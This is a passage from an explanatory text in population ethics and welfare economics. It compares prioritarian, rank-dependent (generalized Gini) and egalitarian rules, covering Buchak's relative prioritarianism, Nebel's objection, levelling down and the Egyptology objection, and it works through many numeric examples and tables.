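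Rank-dependent rules still let us ignore unaffected people sometimes. The economist Udo Ebert proposed the relevant condition in *Measurement of inequality* (1988). As Asheim and Zuber explain in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), it requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the levels of unaffected people, so long as changing those levels does not change anyone's rank. In the sorted notation, suppose that two lists have the same level at certain ranks. If we replace those levels with new ones, the same in both lists, the comparison must not change, provided that both lists are still in order.

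In the opening example, option A puts Ann at 125 and Bob at 200, and option B puts them at 100 and 300. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, A leads B by 25 if Cecil is between 125 and 200, where he is in the middle under both options. If Cecil drops below 125, he becomes the worst off under A but stays in the middle under B, and A's lead shrinks. It disappears when he reaches 112.5, and B leads by 25 once he is at 100 or lower. A's lead also shrinks if Cecil rises above 200, and it disappears at 212.5. Once he is above 300, B leads by 175, because Bob is now in the middle under both options and his loss from choosing A counts three times as much as it did when he was at the top.

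Ebert's condition excludes some rules that are sensitive to distribution. One is Broome's rule, which multiplies people's levels in pairs and adds the products. Suppose Ann and Bob could be at (5, 5) or (3, 8), with Cecil worse off than both. If Cecil is at 0.5, the equal option wins by 30 to 29.5. If he is at 2, the unequal option wins by 46 to 45, although everyone's rank is the same.

The condition does for rank-dependent rules roughly what separability does for prioritarian ones. Among lists that keep people in the same order, it is just separability, so we can again use one person's gain to measure everyone else's and arrive at a sum:

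u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + … + uₙ(sₙ)

Under full separability, anonymity forces all these functions to be the same g. Under the weakened separability, each rank can have its own function, because the sorted list is unchanged when two people swap levels. If the ranking must also stay the same under every change of zero and unit, the functions must be straight lines, and Pigou-Dalton makes their slopes fall from the worst off to the best off. The result is the generalized Gini rule. Sakamoto credits Ebert with the full theorem, which assumes anonymity, Pareto, continuity, Pigou-Dalton, the weakened separability, and comparable levels and differences.

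The theorem does not explain why an unaffected person should matter through rank alone, so defenders of rank-dependent weights need to explain why order, in particular, affects how much people's welfare counts. Someone who thinks Cecil is relevant might expect the distance between him and Ann to count as well, and someone who thinks he is irrelevant will see no reason to accept only the weaker condition.

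### A chain and its links

Buchak offers such an account, which she calls relative prioritarianism. On this view, people who are worse off than others get more weight, but inequality is not bad in itself. Philosophers have usually classed the generalized Gini rule as egalitarian, partly because we can write its score as the average minus a penalty for inequality. Philosophers disagree about whether Buchak's view is egalitarianism under another name.

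Buchak's central distinction is between the value of a part and its weight in the whole. Suppose two engineers agree on the strength of every link in a chain. One thinks the chain is as strong as its average link, and the other thinks it is as strong as its weakest. They disagree only about how much each link contributes. A link keeps its strength if we move it to another chain, but its weight depends on which chain it is in.

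The weight can be divided among several parts. A long jumper's score could be two thirds of the best jump plus one third of the second best. Each jump's contribution to the score would then depend on the other jumps, although its length would not. Officials could adopt this rule without thinking that the gaps between jumps matter.

Applied to welfare, the distinction separates three views that all score outcomes by how individuals fare. Utilitarians count each person's welfare at face value and give everyone the same weight. Prioritarians also weight everyone equally, but they first transform each person's welfare using g. Relative prioritarians count welfare at face value but make the weights depend on rank. On their view, if Ann goes from 100 to 110, the gain is worth ten units morally as well as to her, however well off she is, but it contributes less to the good of the group if she is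 near the top. Cecil's level can therefore affect the ranking of A and B without affecting how good Ann's life is, and without his relation to her having any value of its own.

An obvious objection is that unequal weights make some people matter more than others. Buchak answers that equal treatment requires only anonymity, which rank-dependent rules satisfy. Utilitarians also use weights, which happen to be equal. Buchak denies that a sum or average is the default meaning of "overall"; the overall strength of a chain, for example, is the strength of its weakest link.

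Buchak also thinks that prioritarians are committed to a kind of value that is good for nobody. On their view, a gain to someone badly off has more moral value than it has for that person, and the excess does not benefit anyone else. Relative prioritarians have no such excess to explain. This argument will persuade only people who think that all value is value for someone, and prioritarians can reply that g just describes how urgent a benefit is.

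The analogies show that the view is coherent, but not that societies resemble chains. A chain depends on its weakest link because every link carries the whole load, and welfare has no similar mechanism. Buchak relies instead on a conceptual link between how good things are in a society and how its members fare, and takes this link to be stronger for the worse off, which is close to the conclusion itself. Anyone who doubts that rank matters can reply that the link's strength depends on how badly off people are, rather than on how many others are better off.

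For support, Buchak cites the philosopher Larry Temkin's observation that we are moved by how a typical poor person in the United States fares relative to other Americans, even though that person is well off by historical standards. Prioritarians can explain some of this reaction, since a poor American is worse off than the richer Americans who might pay for the help. They have more trouble if the reaction would be weaker in a country where everyone lived at that level, because on their view helping the same person by the same amount has the same moral value in both countries.

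### Combining rank weights with a concave g

Some people agree that position matters but also think that a given benefit is more urgent at a low level than at a high one, even for someone who is alone in the world. For them, Buchak suggests hybrid prioritarianism, which applies rank weights to g(welfare):

k₁g(s₁) + k₂g(s₂) + … + kₙg(sₙ)

With the square root as g and weights of 5, 3 and 1, the hybrid ranks A above B both when Cecil is at 150 (106.8 to 104.1) and when he is at 0 (47.7 to 47.3). In the second case, the weights and the square root each favour B when used alone. They give Ann enough priority to outweigh Bob's larger loss only when combined. The hybrid still violates separability, because it ranks B above A, by 122.0 to 118.3, if Cecil is at 400.

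Asheim and Zuber derive this form by adding a condition to Ebert's, which allows each rank to have its own function. They require the comparison between two changes in welfare, such as a rise from 1 to 4 and a rise from 4 to 9, to be the same at every rank. All the functions are then multiples of a single g. They also find that g doesn't have to be concave. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, a transfer to the next person down gives the recipient's gain at least 5/3 times the weight of the donor's loss. The rule therefore satisfies Pigou-Dalton even if g gets steeper, as long as its slope at a higher level is always less than 5/3 times its slope at a lower one.

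The limit on steepness matters when welfare levels can be negative. Sakamoto shows that rank weights combined with the Atkinson family then violate Pigou-Dalton in general. The square root, for example, becomes −√(−w) below zero, which gets steeper without limit as w approaches zero. Moving a little welfare from someone just below zero to someone far below zero can therefore lower the score, whatever finite weights we choose.

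Sakamoto sees the combination as a way to show concern for both inequality and poverty, and argues that it approximates several rival theories of justice, which would then differ only in how strongly they respond to each. But the hybrid loses much of the appeal of rank weights. Unless g is a straight line, the rule again depends on a zero or a unit. If Ann is the only person, her rank weight makes no difference and g determines the ranking, so a stranger may again have to act against her interests.

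### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Buchak's 2017 argument starts from choices under risk. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked how people would rank societies from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they would turn out to be. Harsanyi assumed they would assign themselves an equal chance of being each person and maximise expected welfare, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls thought they could not assign probabilities and would choose the society whose worst position is best, which leads to maximin. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces his theory of rational choice.

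The replacement is risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose someone has a steady job that guarantees a level of 4, and could leave it for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of giving them a level of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected level is 4.01, slightly better than staying. We can also calculate this in layers. The person is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a further 1.

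According to Buchak, rational people may decide for themselves how much these chances count. A risk function r(p) converts the probability of getting at least a certain layer into its weight. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

and the person should stay. A bolder person with r(p) = √p values it at about 4.88 and should leave. Both are rational on this theory, whereas expected utility theory allows only r(p) = p.

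A society can have the same distribution, with 20% of people at 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. From behind the veil, living in this society is the same gamble as the start-up. A cautious person would prefer a society with everyone at 4, and ranking societies by that person's preferences gives the generalized Gini rule with I(p) = r(p).

Since reasonable people have different risk functions, Buchak needs to say which one to use, and she bases her answer on the choices we make for others. In her example, an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should choose ice unless we know that the acquaintance would take the risk, even if we would choose heat for ourselves. Learning that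 most people would choose heat would not change this, although learning that most people prefer chocolate might well settle which ice cream to buy for someone. In general, she thinks we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason.

Caution may not be the only reason the shoulder case is persuasive. Heat could cause an injury, while ice at worst leaves the pain as it was, and many people think causing harm is worse than failing to relieve it. In a cleaner case, both treatments would leave the patient better off.

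Even if we should be cautious when choosing for strangers, it doesn't follow that we should rank societies in the same way. Buchak offers two ways to connect them. On the first, adopting a cautious attitude is part of being fair, just as not knowing one's identity is. On the second, we owe a justification to everyone who would have done better under another policy, and we owe a stronger one to those who are worse off. A well-off group might accept losing 20 units so that a worse-off group could gain 10, but might reasonably object to losing 2,000 for the same purpose.

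This second line of argument explains why we should choose a rule between utilitarianism and maximin. It does not by itself favour ranks over levels, since a prioritarian can also say that people at low levels of welfare are owed more justification. The ranks come from the theory of risk, in which the weight of a possible result depends on how it compares with the others.

Critics are likely to challenge the argument there. Suppose three equally likely states of the world replace Ann, Bob and Cecil, and r(p) is p². A single person then prefers a gamble on 125, 200 and 150 to a gamble on 100, 300 and 150, but reverses this preference if the third state would bring 0 in both gambles. This reversal violates expected utility theory's sure-thing principle, which requires us to ignore any state in which both gambles give the same result. Buchak acknowledges that this principle is the counterpart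 of separability for people. The sure-thing principle may be easier to defend than separability, because only one of the three states will occur, whereas Ann, Bob and Cecil all exist. The veil argument therefore supports a disputed claim about people with a claim about risk that is at least as disputed.

Buchak's theory helps to explain a finding by the health economist Erik Nord. In a survey about the distribution of health care, people counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most of them were much less cautious about risks to their own health. On Buchak's view, each person may choose how much risk to accept, but a policy for everyone must use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and most people are less cautious than that.

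### Nebel's objection

So far each policy has had a known outcome. Nebel asks what happens when people behind the veil are also unsure of a policy's outcome. In the following cases, a coin toss determines the levels of two people, Cat and Dan. Both are equally cautious, giving a weight of 3/4 to the worse side of the coin and 1/4 to the better. The rank-dependent rule likewise gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse-off person and 1/4 to the better-off one.

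| Prospect | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Score of the outcome: heads, tails | Value of the prospect: to Cat, to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 |

One method is to score each outcome first and then apply the cautious attitude to the scores. C scores 32 either way, so it gets 32. D gets 3/4 × 29 + 1/4 × 39 = 31.5. The method therefore ranks C above D, although Cat and Dan would both prefer D on any sensible theory of risk. D gives Cat an even chance of 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and it gives Dan an even chance of 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32.

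We could instead work out what each prospect is worth to each person and apply the rank weights to those values. D is then worth 3/4 × 29 + 1/4 × 39 = 31.5 and E is worth 32, so we would choose E. But D has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, by 29 to 26 on heads and by 39 to 38 on tails. If we could look at the coin first, we would choose D either way. By this method, we should therefore avoid looking, even though looking does no harm and might slightly benefit everyone.

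Nebel argues that someone behind the veil would use neither method. That person is unsure both who they are and how the coin will land, and has no reason to deal with one kind of uncertainty before the other. They face just four equally likely possibilities: being Cat on heads, Dan on heads, Cat on tails or Dan on tails. The weights on these, from worst to best, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

This method gives the right answer in both earlier comparisons, because D is worth 32 and C and E are each worth 30. But F is worth 31, so the method ranks F above both C and E. C has a better outcome than F on both heads and tails, and E is better than F for both people, in each case by 32 to 31. The veil argument thus leads to a method that can make both kinds of mistake.

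These results are particularly awkward for Buchak. Risk-weighted expected utility requires people to choose a gamble that is better in every state. Buchak also defends the veil by saying that policies must be justifiable to each person, and it is hard to justify a policy that everyone would reasonably reject in favour of another. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody could more easily overrule a unanimous preference.

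Nebel concludes that defenders of rank weights should not appeal to the veil, but does not claim to have refuted the weights. Buchak's argument from value and weight does not use the veil, and *Relative Priority* deals only with outcomes that are certain, which Buchak considers more fundamental. But Buchak accepts that a complete theory must rank uncertain prospects, and some of the difficulty remains no matter how we extend the rule to them.

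### Conflicts that prioritarians can avoid

Prioritarian and rank-dependent rules can both conflict with people's expected welfare, as Carlie and Dave's coin toss showed. Buchak's theory of risk removes the conflict in that case. If Carlie and Dave are as cautious as Cat and Dan, the toss between 80 and 20 is worth 3/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 80 = 35 to each of them, so they too prefer 49 for certain. But cautious people's preferences don't always match the rankings that rank-dependent rules produce.

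Rank-dependent rules can also favour one prospect's outcome however a coin lands, even though everyone has better chances in another prospect. This conflict does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. In the first prospect, heads brings option A with Cecil at 150, and tails brings option B with Cecil at 0. In the second, heads brings option B with Cecil at 150, tails brings option A with Cecil at 0, and everyone gets one extra unit either way. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the first prospect has the better outcome on both heads (1,275 to 1,259) and tails (600 to 584). Yet all three people have better chances in the second. Ann, for example, has an even chance of 126 or 101 instead of 125 or 100.

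Nebel shows that every rule that violates separability for people leads to a version of this conflict, with or without the extra unit. Ex post prioritarianism avoids it because Cecil's contribution is the same in both prospects and the extra unit decides between them. This is an advantage for separability. Carlie could reject the toss out of caution, but nobody has a self-interested reason to prefer the first prospect here.

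A defender of rank weights can reply, as critics of Harsanyi's premise do, that each person's chances don't show how people's outcomes are correlated. In the first prospect, Bob gets his 300 only when Cecil is the worst off, which is when Ann's sacrifice carries less weight. In the second, he gets it when Ann is the worst off. But a defender who replies this way must recommend a prospect to three people who would all do better to refuse it.

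Changing how individuals respond to risk creates a conflict even without rank weights between people. Suppose two people with r(p) = p² face three equally likely states. One prospect gives the first person 125, 200 and 150 in the three states, and the second person 100, 300 and 0. In the alternative, the two people trade levels with each other in the first two states. Both prefer the original prospect. The first person values it at 141.7 and the alternative at 138.9, while the second values them at 66.7 and 63.9. But in every state the two prospects contain the same pair of levels, so by anonymity their outcomes are equally good. Even utilitarians would face this conflict if they accepted Buchak's theory of risk for individuals. Returning to expected utility removes the conflict but brings back the disagreement over Carlie and Dave.

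## Egalitarians who reject separability

Buchak gives more weight to people lower in the order without holding that inequality is bad, but other critics of separability do think it is bad. They think that how people fare compared with others matters in itself, so Cecil is relevant simply because Ann and Bob are compared with him. Ann's rise from 100 to 125 halves the gap between her and Cecil if he is at 150, but widens it if he is at 0.

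Larry Temkin's version of this view starts from complaints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have complaints within a single outcome, depending on how they fare compared with others there, and Temkin calls the concern behind these complaints comparative fairness. Adler's claims, by contrast, compare two outcomes. Cecil has no claim in the opening example because his level is the same under both options. But on Temkin's view he can have a complaint, and the choice can affect its strength even though his welfare stays the same. Suppose he is at 0 and we measure his complaint by adding up the gaps between him and everyone above him. The total is 325 under option A, where Ann and Bob are at 125 and 200, and 400 under option B, where they are at 100 and 300.

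Temkin supports the view with two cases about space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one case, the inhabitants are much better off than people on other planets, and in the other they are much worse off. Their own level of well-being and the size of the benefit are the same in both cases, so prioritarians must say that diverting the asteroid has the same moral value in each. Temkin finds this implausible, and thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else.

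Prioritarians can reply that the cases differ, but that helping this planet has the same value in each. When its inhabitants are better off than everyone else, we may regret that the minerals cannot go to the worse-off people elsewhere. This regret could explain why we feel less enthusiasm for helping the planet in that case. But it does not justify a smaller sacrifice, because the travellers cannot help the others whatever they do. Prioritarians who give this reply have to treat Temkin's judgement about the sacrifice as a mistake that the regret explains.

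We can remove the regret by comparing a planet whose inhabitants are worse off than everyone else with an identical planet whose inhabitants are the only people in the universe. Nobody is worse off than the planet's inhabitants in either case. If the travellers should still sacrifice more in the first case, the only possible reason is that other people are better off. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) similarly asks whether helping the sick child in Nagel's example would be just as urgent if he had no healthier sibling. Parfit suspects that Nagel would say yes, in which case Nagel is really a prioritarian.

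### Two groups that have never met

Inequality often has bad effects, such as envy or the power some people gain over others. To set these effects aside, Parfit imagines a divided world, in which two groups of equal size do not know of each other, perhaps because no one has yet crossed the Atlantic. He compares two cases: in one, one group is at 100 and the other at 200, and in the other, everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal case, at 150, but we may still think the equal one is better. Inequality cannot have bad effects here, so if it is our reason for preferring the equal case, we must think it is bad in itself.

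Parfit calls people who think this telic egalitarians. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves injustice, so they do not object to the divided world, where no one has treated anyone unjustly. Prioritarians can prefer the equal world without appealing to inequality, because the gains go to people at a lower level, but only if g is curved enough. With the square root, the divided world is as good as one with everyone at 145.7, so it still ranks above the equal world. With −1/w, it is only as good as one with everyone at 133.3, so the equal world ranks higher. In a later printing, Parfit put everyone in the equal world at 145, which still ranks slightly below the divided world with the square root.

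Everyone's level differs between these two worlds, so preferring one to the other does not violate separability. To test separability, suppose we can raise the group at 100 to 140 while the level of the group across the ocean stays the same. For prioritarians, the improvement has the same value whatever the other group's level. Under the generalized Gini rule with odd-number weights, scaled to add up to 1, the improvement adds 30 to the score if the other group is at 200 but only 10 if that group is at 100.

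Telic egalitarians have a reason to accept this kind of dependence. Parfit thinks their view naturally covers people of every time and place. On this view, any inequality between us and the peasants of the Inca empire or the hunter-gatherers of the Stone Age is bad. Some egalitarians limit the view to people who stand in some relation to one another, but without that limit it is meant to take distant and long-dead people into account.

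### Levelling down

Parfit's main objection to telic egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in one way, however it happens. Suppose that some people are blind and a disaster blinds everyone else. The inequality is gone, but the people who were already blind gain nothing. A telic egalitarian has to say that the change is good in one respect, which many people find absurd.

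Egalitarians can answer that they value people being better off as well as equality, so they can condemn the disaster on balance. Parfit calls those who always condemn such changes on balance moderate egalitarians, and in our terms they accept the Pareto condition. He shows that they can still give equality substantial weight. If nobody is worse off in the more unequal of two outcomes, the extra inequality can come only from benefits to some people, so a large increase in inequality requires large benefits. Moderates can therefore rank half the population at 100 and half at 200 above everyone at 100, while ranking half at 70 and half at 200 below it. A generalized Gini rule for two people with weights of 4 and 1 gives this ranking, with scores of 600, 500 and 480.

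This answer is incomplete, because the objection is that levelling down is not good in any respect. Temkin accepts that it is good in one respect. He thinks the objection relies on the principle that an outcome can be better or worse in some respect only if it is better or worse for someone. He rejects this principle because of cases in which a woman can either conceive a child now, whose life would be barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and conceive a different child, who would be happy. Having the first child seems worse, but it is not worse for that child, who would otherwise not exist, or for the second child, who never exists.

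Prioritarians can revise the principle to cover this case. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, waiting would be better for the happy child, and the revised principle counts that benefit. It still implies that levelling down is in no way good. Parfit puts less weight on the principle than on the levelling-down objection itself. People who believe in retribution think it bad if murderers escape punishment, even when punishing them would help nobody, and Parfit doubts that we could refute them just by pointing out that it helps nobody. He concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

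Prioritarians can also press the objection without any such principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether (1, 1, 5, 5) is better in any respect than (3, 7, 10, 15), when the people at the bottom are so much worse off. The gaps are smaller in the first outcome but larger relative to the average, so its Gini coefficient is higher (0.33 rather than 0.28). An egalitarian who uses that coefficient can avoid this problem by saying that the first outcome is worse in terms of equality too. That reply is harder to make about the disaster that blinds everyone, because it leaves no inequality on any measure.

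None of this settles whether separability is true. Moderate egalitarians and prioritarians agree that levelling down is worse on balance, and disagree only about whether anything counts in its favour.

### Total welfare minus a penalty

The decomposition theorem shows how little a ranking can tell us about such reasons. It says that any ranking that satisfies Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton and continuity can be written as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality:

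w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ − I(w₁, w₂, … , wₙ)

Here I stands for the penalty, not for Buchak's importance function. We can find the penalty by multiplying the equal level by the number of people and subtracting that from the total. With the square root as g, the equal level of (1, 9) is 4, because the square roots add up to 4 in both (1, 9) and (4, 4). The total is 10 in the unequal outcome and 8 in the equal one, so the penalty is 2. The penalty is the amount of welfare we could give up in return for perfect equality without making the outcome worse.

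Continuity guarantees that there is an equal level. Leximin, which is not continuous, ranks (1, 9) above (1, 1) but below any outcome where both people have the same level above 1, so no equal level matches (1, 9). Pigou-Dalton guarantees that the penalty behaves like a measure of inequality. A transfer that narrows a gap makes the outcome better without changing the total, so the equal level rises and the penalty falls.

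For the generalized Gini rule with odd-number weights, the penalty is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people. The table uses this rule and the square-root rule to compare putting Ann and Bob at 4 and 9 with putting them at 0 and 16, both when Cecil is at 1 and when he is at 25. Each score is the total minus the penalty.

| Ann, Bob, Cecil | Total | Square-root penalty | Square-root score | Gini penalty | Gini score |
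|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 1 | 14 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 5.33 | 8.67 |
| 0, 16, 1 | 17 | 8.67 | 8.33 | 10.67 | 6.33 |
| 4, 9, 25 | 38 | 4.67 | 33.33 | 14.00 | 24.00 |
| 0, 16, 25 | 41 | 14.00 | 27.00 | 16.67 | 24.33 |

The second option always has 3 more units of total welfare, so the first is better only if its penalty is lower by more than 3. Under the square-root rule, the difference in penalties is 6.67 when Cecil's welfare is 1 and 9.33 when it is 25. The difference is always greater than 3, so the ranking never changes. Under the Gini rule, the difference falls from 5.33 to 2.67 as Cecil's welfare rises from 1 to 25, so the ranking reverses.

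A prioritarian ranking can therefore be written with an egalitarian formula. If the person at 9 in (1, 9) falls to 1, the square-root penalty drops from 2 to 0, as an egalitarian's penalty would. Prioritarians can answer that the penalty is only a by-product of the arithmetic and that they see nothing good in its disappearance. But this answer is about their reasons for the ranking, and the ranking is the same whichever reasons they give.

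### Whether the views differ in their rankings or their reasons

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, holds that egalitarians and prioritarians differ in how they rank outcomes. He says both views give value to equality, but prioritarians score outcomes with a separable sum and egalitarians do not. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, gives a simplified version of one of Broome's examples. An egalitarian might rank (2, 2, 2, 2) above (4, 1, 2, 2) because it is perfectly equal, but rank (4, 1, 1, 1) above (2, 2, 1, 1) because it has a higher total and neither outcome is equal. In both comparisons, the first two people get either (2, 2) or (4, 1) and the others are unaffected, so no prioritarian can agree with both judgements. The judgements are still consistent with each other, since the generalized Gini rule with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, from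 worst off to best off, yields both, by 28 to 27 and by 20 to 19.

Enflo replies that the example relies on the disputed assumption that prioritarians must accept separability. "Worse off" can mean worse off than other people, as in Buchak's view, or worse off than one would be at some higher level, as in Parfit's. Enflo counts both views as prioritarian, so a prioritarian ranking need not be separable.

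Enflo also proves that the basic demands of the two views are equivalent. For egalitarians, if two outcomes have the same total and differ only in the levels of two people, the one with the smaller gap between those people is better. For prioritarians, if we can give the same benefit to either of two people, giving it to the worse off is better. Starting from (3, 5), for instance, a benefit of 2 leads to (5, 5) or (3, 7). These outcomes have the same total, and helping the worse-off person leaves the smaller gap. Enflo concludes that any formula suitable for one view is suitable for the other.

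The economist Marc Fleurbaey likewise denies that the two views must rank outcomes differently. According to Enflo, he thinks that egalitarians could use a separable formula and that prioritarianism should either count as a view about relations between people or go by another name.

This dispute is partly about words. If prioritarianism is additive by definition, as it is here, then Broome is right that separability distinguishes it from the generalized Gini rule. If any rule that satisfies Pigou-Dalton counts as prioritarian, then separability does not distinguish prioritarianism from that rule. Enflo infers that we need not choose between the two theories for practical purposes. But we would still have to choose between a separable and a non-separable formula, and that choice can determine whether Ann and Bob end up at 4 and 9 or at 0 and 16.

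Parfit distinguishes egalitarians from prioritarians by their reasons. Both give priority to the worse off, but egalitarians do so to reduce inequality, whereas prioritarians do so "for other reasons". Buchak's distinction between value and weight is also about reasons, since it allows someone to accept a rank-dependent ranking without believing that inequality is bad. If Parfit and Buchak are right, accepting a particular ranking does not by itself make someone an egalitarian or a prioritarian. An egalitarian could accept the square-root ranking, and someone who rejects separability need not be an egalitarian.

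Still, the egalitarian reason fits badly with a separable ranking. If it matters in itself how Ann fares compared with Cecil, changing Cecil's welfare should sometimes change which option is better. An egalitarian who uses the square-root rule has to believe that the resulting changes in the penalties never affect the ranking, however much Cecil's welfare changes. The decomposition theorem shows that some penalty has this property, but it gives an egalitarian no reason to choose that penalty over one based on the gaps between people.

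The reasons can also affect rankings when outcomes are uncertain. Broome describes two alternatives, G and H, such that egalitarians must rank G higher and prioritarians must rank them equally. The two coin tosses from the discussion of Harsanyi's premise show how this might happen. The first guarantees equality and the second guarantees a gap of 100, but both have an expected sum of square roots of 10, so ex post prioritarians rank them equally. The expected value of total welfare minus the square-root penalty is 100 for the first toss and 50 for the second. This score therefore favors guaranteed equality, even though it ranks all certain outcomes in the same way as the sum of square roots.

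The second score is the number of people multiplied by their equal level, so using it gives the equal-level rule that Alexandrie examined. Under that rule, Anandi's treatment could depend on her neighbour's level. An egalitarian can therefore rank risk-free outcomes as a prioritarian does and still have to consider unaffected people when there is risk.

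## The Egyptology objection and how it reaches rank-dependent rules

Telic egalitarians think it bad if we fare better or worse than Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Their critics find it absurd that such distant people could bear on a present choice. Philosophers first made this complaint about average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. In a 1981 review essay, *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan objected that on this rule, whether someone should have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Three years later, in *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit used the ancient Egyptians as his example. If they had very good lives, a child born now is more likely to lower the average. But, Parfit wrote, "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

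Suppose ten people are alive now, all at a level of 60, and ten people lived in ancient Egypt. A couple could have a child who would be at 50. If the Egyptians were at 20, the average without the child is 40. The child would raise it to 40.5, so the birth would be good on the average rule. If the Egyptians were at 70, the average without the child is 65. The child would lower it to 64.3, so the birth would be bad. The child's life is the same in both cases, and so are the lives of everyone else alive now. On the total rule, the birth adds 50 either way.

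Defenders of the average rule had a reason to count the dead. If the average covers only people who survive a choice, killing anyone below the average raises it. Parfit suggested averaging over everyone who ever lives, so that a victim still counts and killing them only removes the welfare they would have had. We could instead keep the victims and leave out people who died before the choice, since we can do nothing for them. McMahan shows that leaving out these earlier people can change the ranking.

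In McMahan's example, we can add either 100,000 people at a level of 5 or 1,000 people at a level of 50. We have reliable information about 10,000 living people, all at a level of 1. If we average over them and the newcomers, adding the smaller group is better, with an average of 5.45 rather than 4.64. If we also include a million people from the recent past who were at a level of 1, adding the larger group is better, with an average of 1.36 rather than 1.05. The average before the addition is 1 in both calculations, so the number of past people alone reverses the ranking. Anyone who averages over all the people they know about would have to change their mind if records of that million were discovered.

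### Able, Baker and Rick

Under rank-dependent rules, an unaffected person's welfare can determine which option is better even when the population is fixed, as Cecil's did for Ann and Bob. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change raises Able's welfare from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker's from 100 to 90. Rick is unaffected, and might have lived in ancient Egypt or might live on Mars. The table gives the generalized Gini scores with weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. Rick's welfare levels of 70 and 10 come from the encyclopedia, and the last row adds a level of 200.

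| Rick's level | Score without the change | Score with the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 390 | 392 | better |
| 10 | 230 | 228 | worse |
| 200 | 550 | 542 | worse |

Baker loses 2.5 units for every unit that Able gains, so the change raises the score only if Able's weight is more than 2.5 times Baker's. When Rick is between them, their weights are 3 and 1, and the ratio of 3 is high enough. When Rick is below both, Able is in the middle, and the weights of 2 and 1 give a ratio of 2, which is too low. When Rick is above both, Baker is in the middle, and the weights of 3 and 2 give a ratio of 1.5, which is also too low. Rick's own welfare adds the same amount to the scores before and after the change, so he affects the result only by changing the ratio of Able's weight to Baker's.

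The change is an improvement only if Rick's level is between 52 and 92. As with Cecil, the result doesn't switch exactly where Rick passes Able or Baker.

We can extend the weights to larger populations by counting up from the best-off person, who has a weight of 1. Suppose that a unaffected people are above both Able and Baker, and m are between them. Baker's weight is then a + 1 and Able's is a + m + 2, so the exchange rate is

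(a + m + 2) / (a + 1)

People below both of them don't affect the rate. The rate exceeds 2.5 only if m, the number of people between them, is greater than 1.5a + 0.5, where a is the number of people above Baker. If nobody is above Baker, one person in between is enough. If two people are above Baker, four are needed. To apply the rule, a government would need to know both numbers for the whole reference group, including the dead if they belong to it.

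Prioritarians can disagree about whether the change for Able and Baker is an improvement, but none of them needs to know Rick's welfare level to judge it. The change makes things worse if g is the square root and better if g(w) is −1/w.

### From remote people to all unaffected people

The argument against the generalized Gini rule has two premises:

1. If unaffected people are remote from everyone a choice affects, their welfare levels make no difference to which option is better.
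2. Under the generalized Gini rule, Rick's level can determine whether the change for Able and Baker is an improvement, even if he lived in ancient Egypt.
3. Therefore, the generalized Gini rule ranks some outcomes wrongly.

The second premise is a mathematical fact if the reference group includes everyone who ever lives. Some defenders of rank weights avoid this premise by choosing a smaller reference group. Defenders who include everyone must deny the first premise, as telic egalitarians do.

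Given anonymity, the first premise implies separability wherever there is at least one remote person, even though the premise covers only remote people and separability also covers unaffected neighbours. Suppose that Able and Baker have an unaffected neighbour, Nora, at 70, and that Rick, who is remote, is at 10. By anonymity, we can swap Nora's and Rick's levels in both outcomes without changing how good either outcome is. Rick is now at 70, and by the first premise we can move him to 200 without changing the ranking. If we then swap the two levels back, Rick is at 10 again and Nora is at 200. The ranking is still the same, so Nora's level is as irrelevant to it as Rick's.

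Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, nevertheless argue that someone can find the objection troubling without accepting full separability. They describe an egalitarian who cares only about inequality between people in some significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create someone whose life would be slightly good but much worse than others' in their community. We may disagree with this, but it isn't absurd in the way consulting the Egyptians is. The view avoids the argument about Nora by giving up anonymity, since it ranks outcomes by who is related to whom as well as by the list of welfare levels.

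### Irrelevance, ignorance and the price of research

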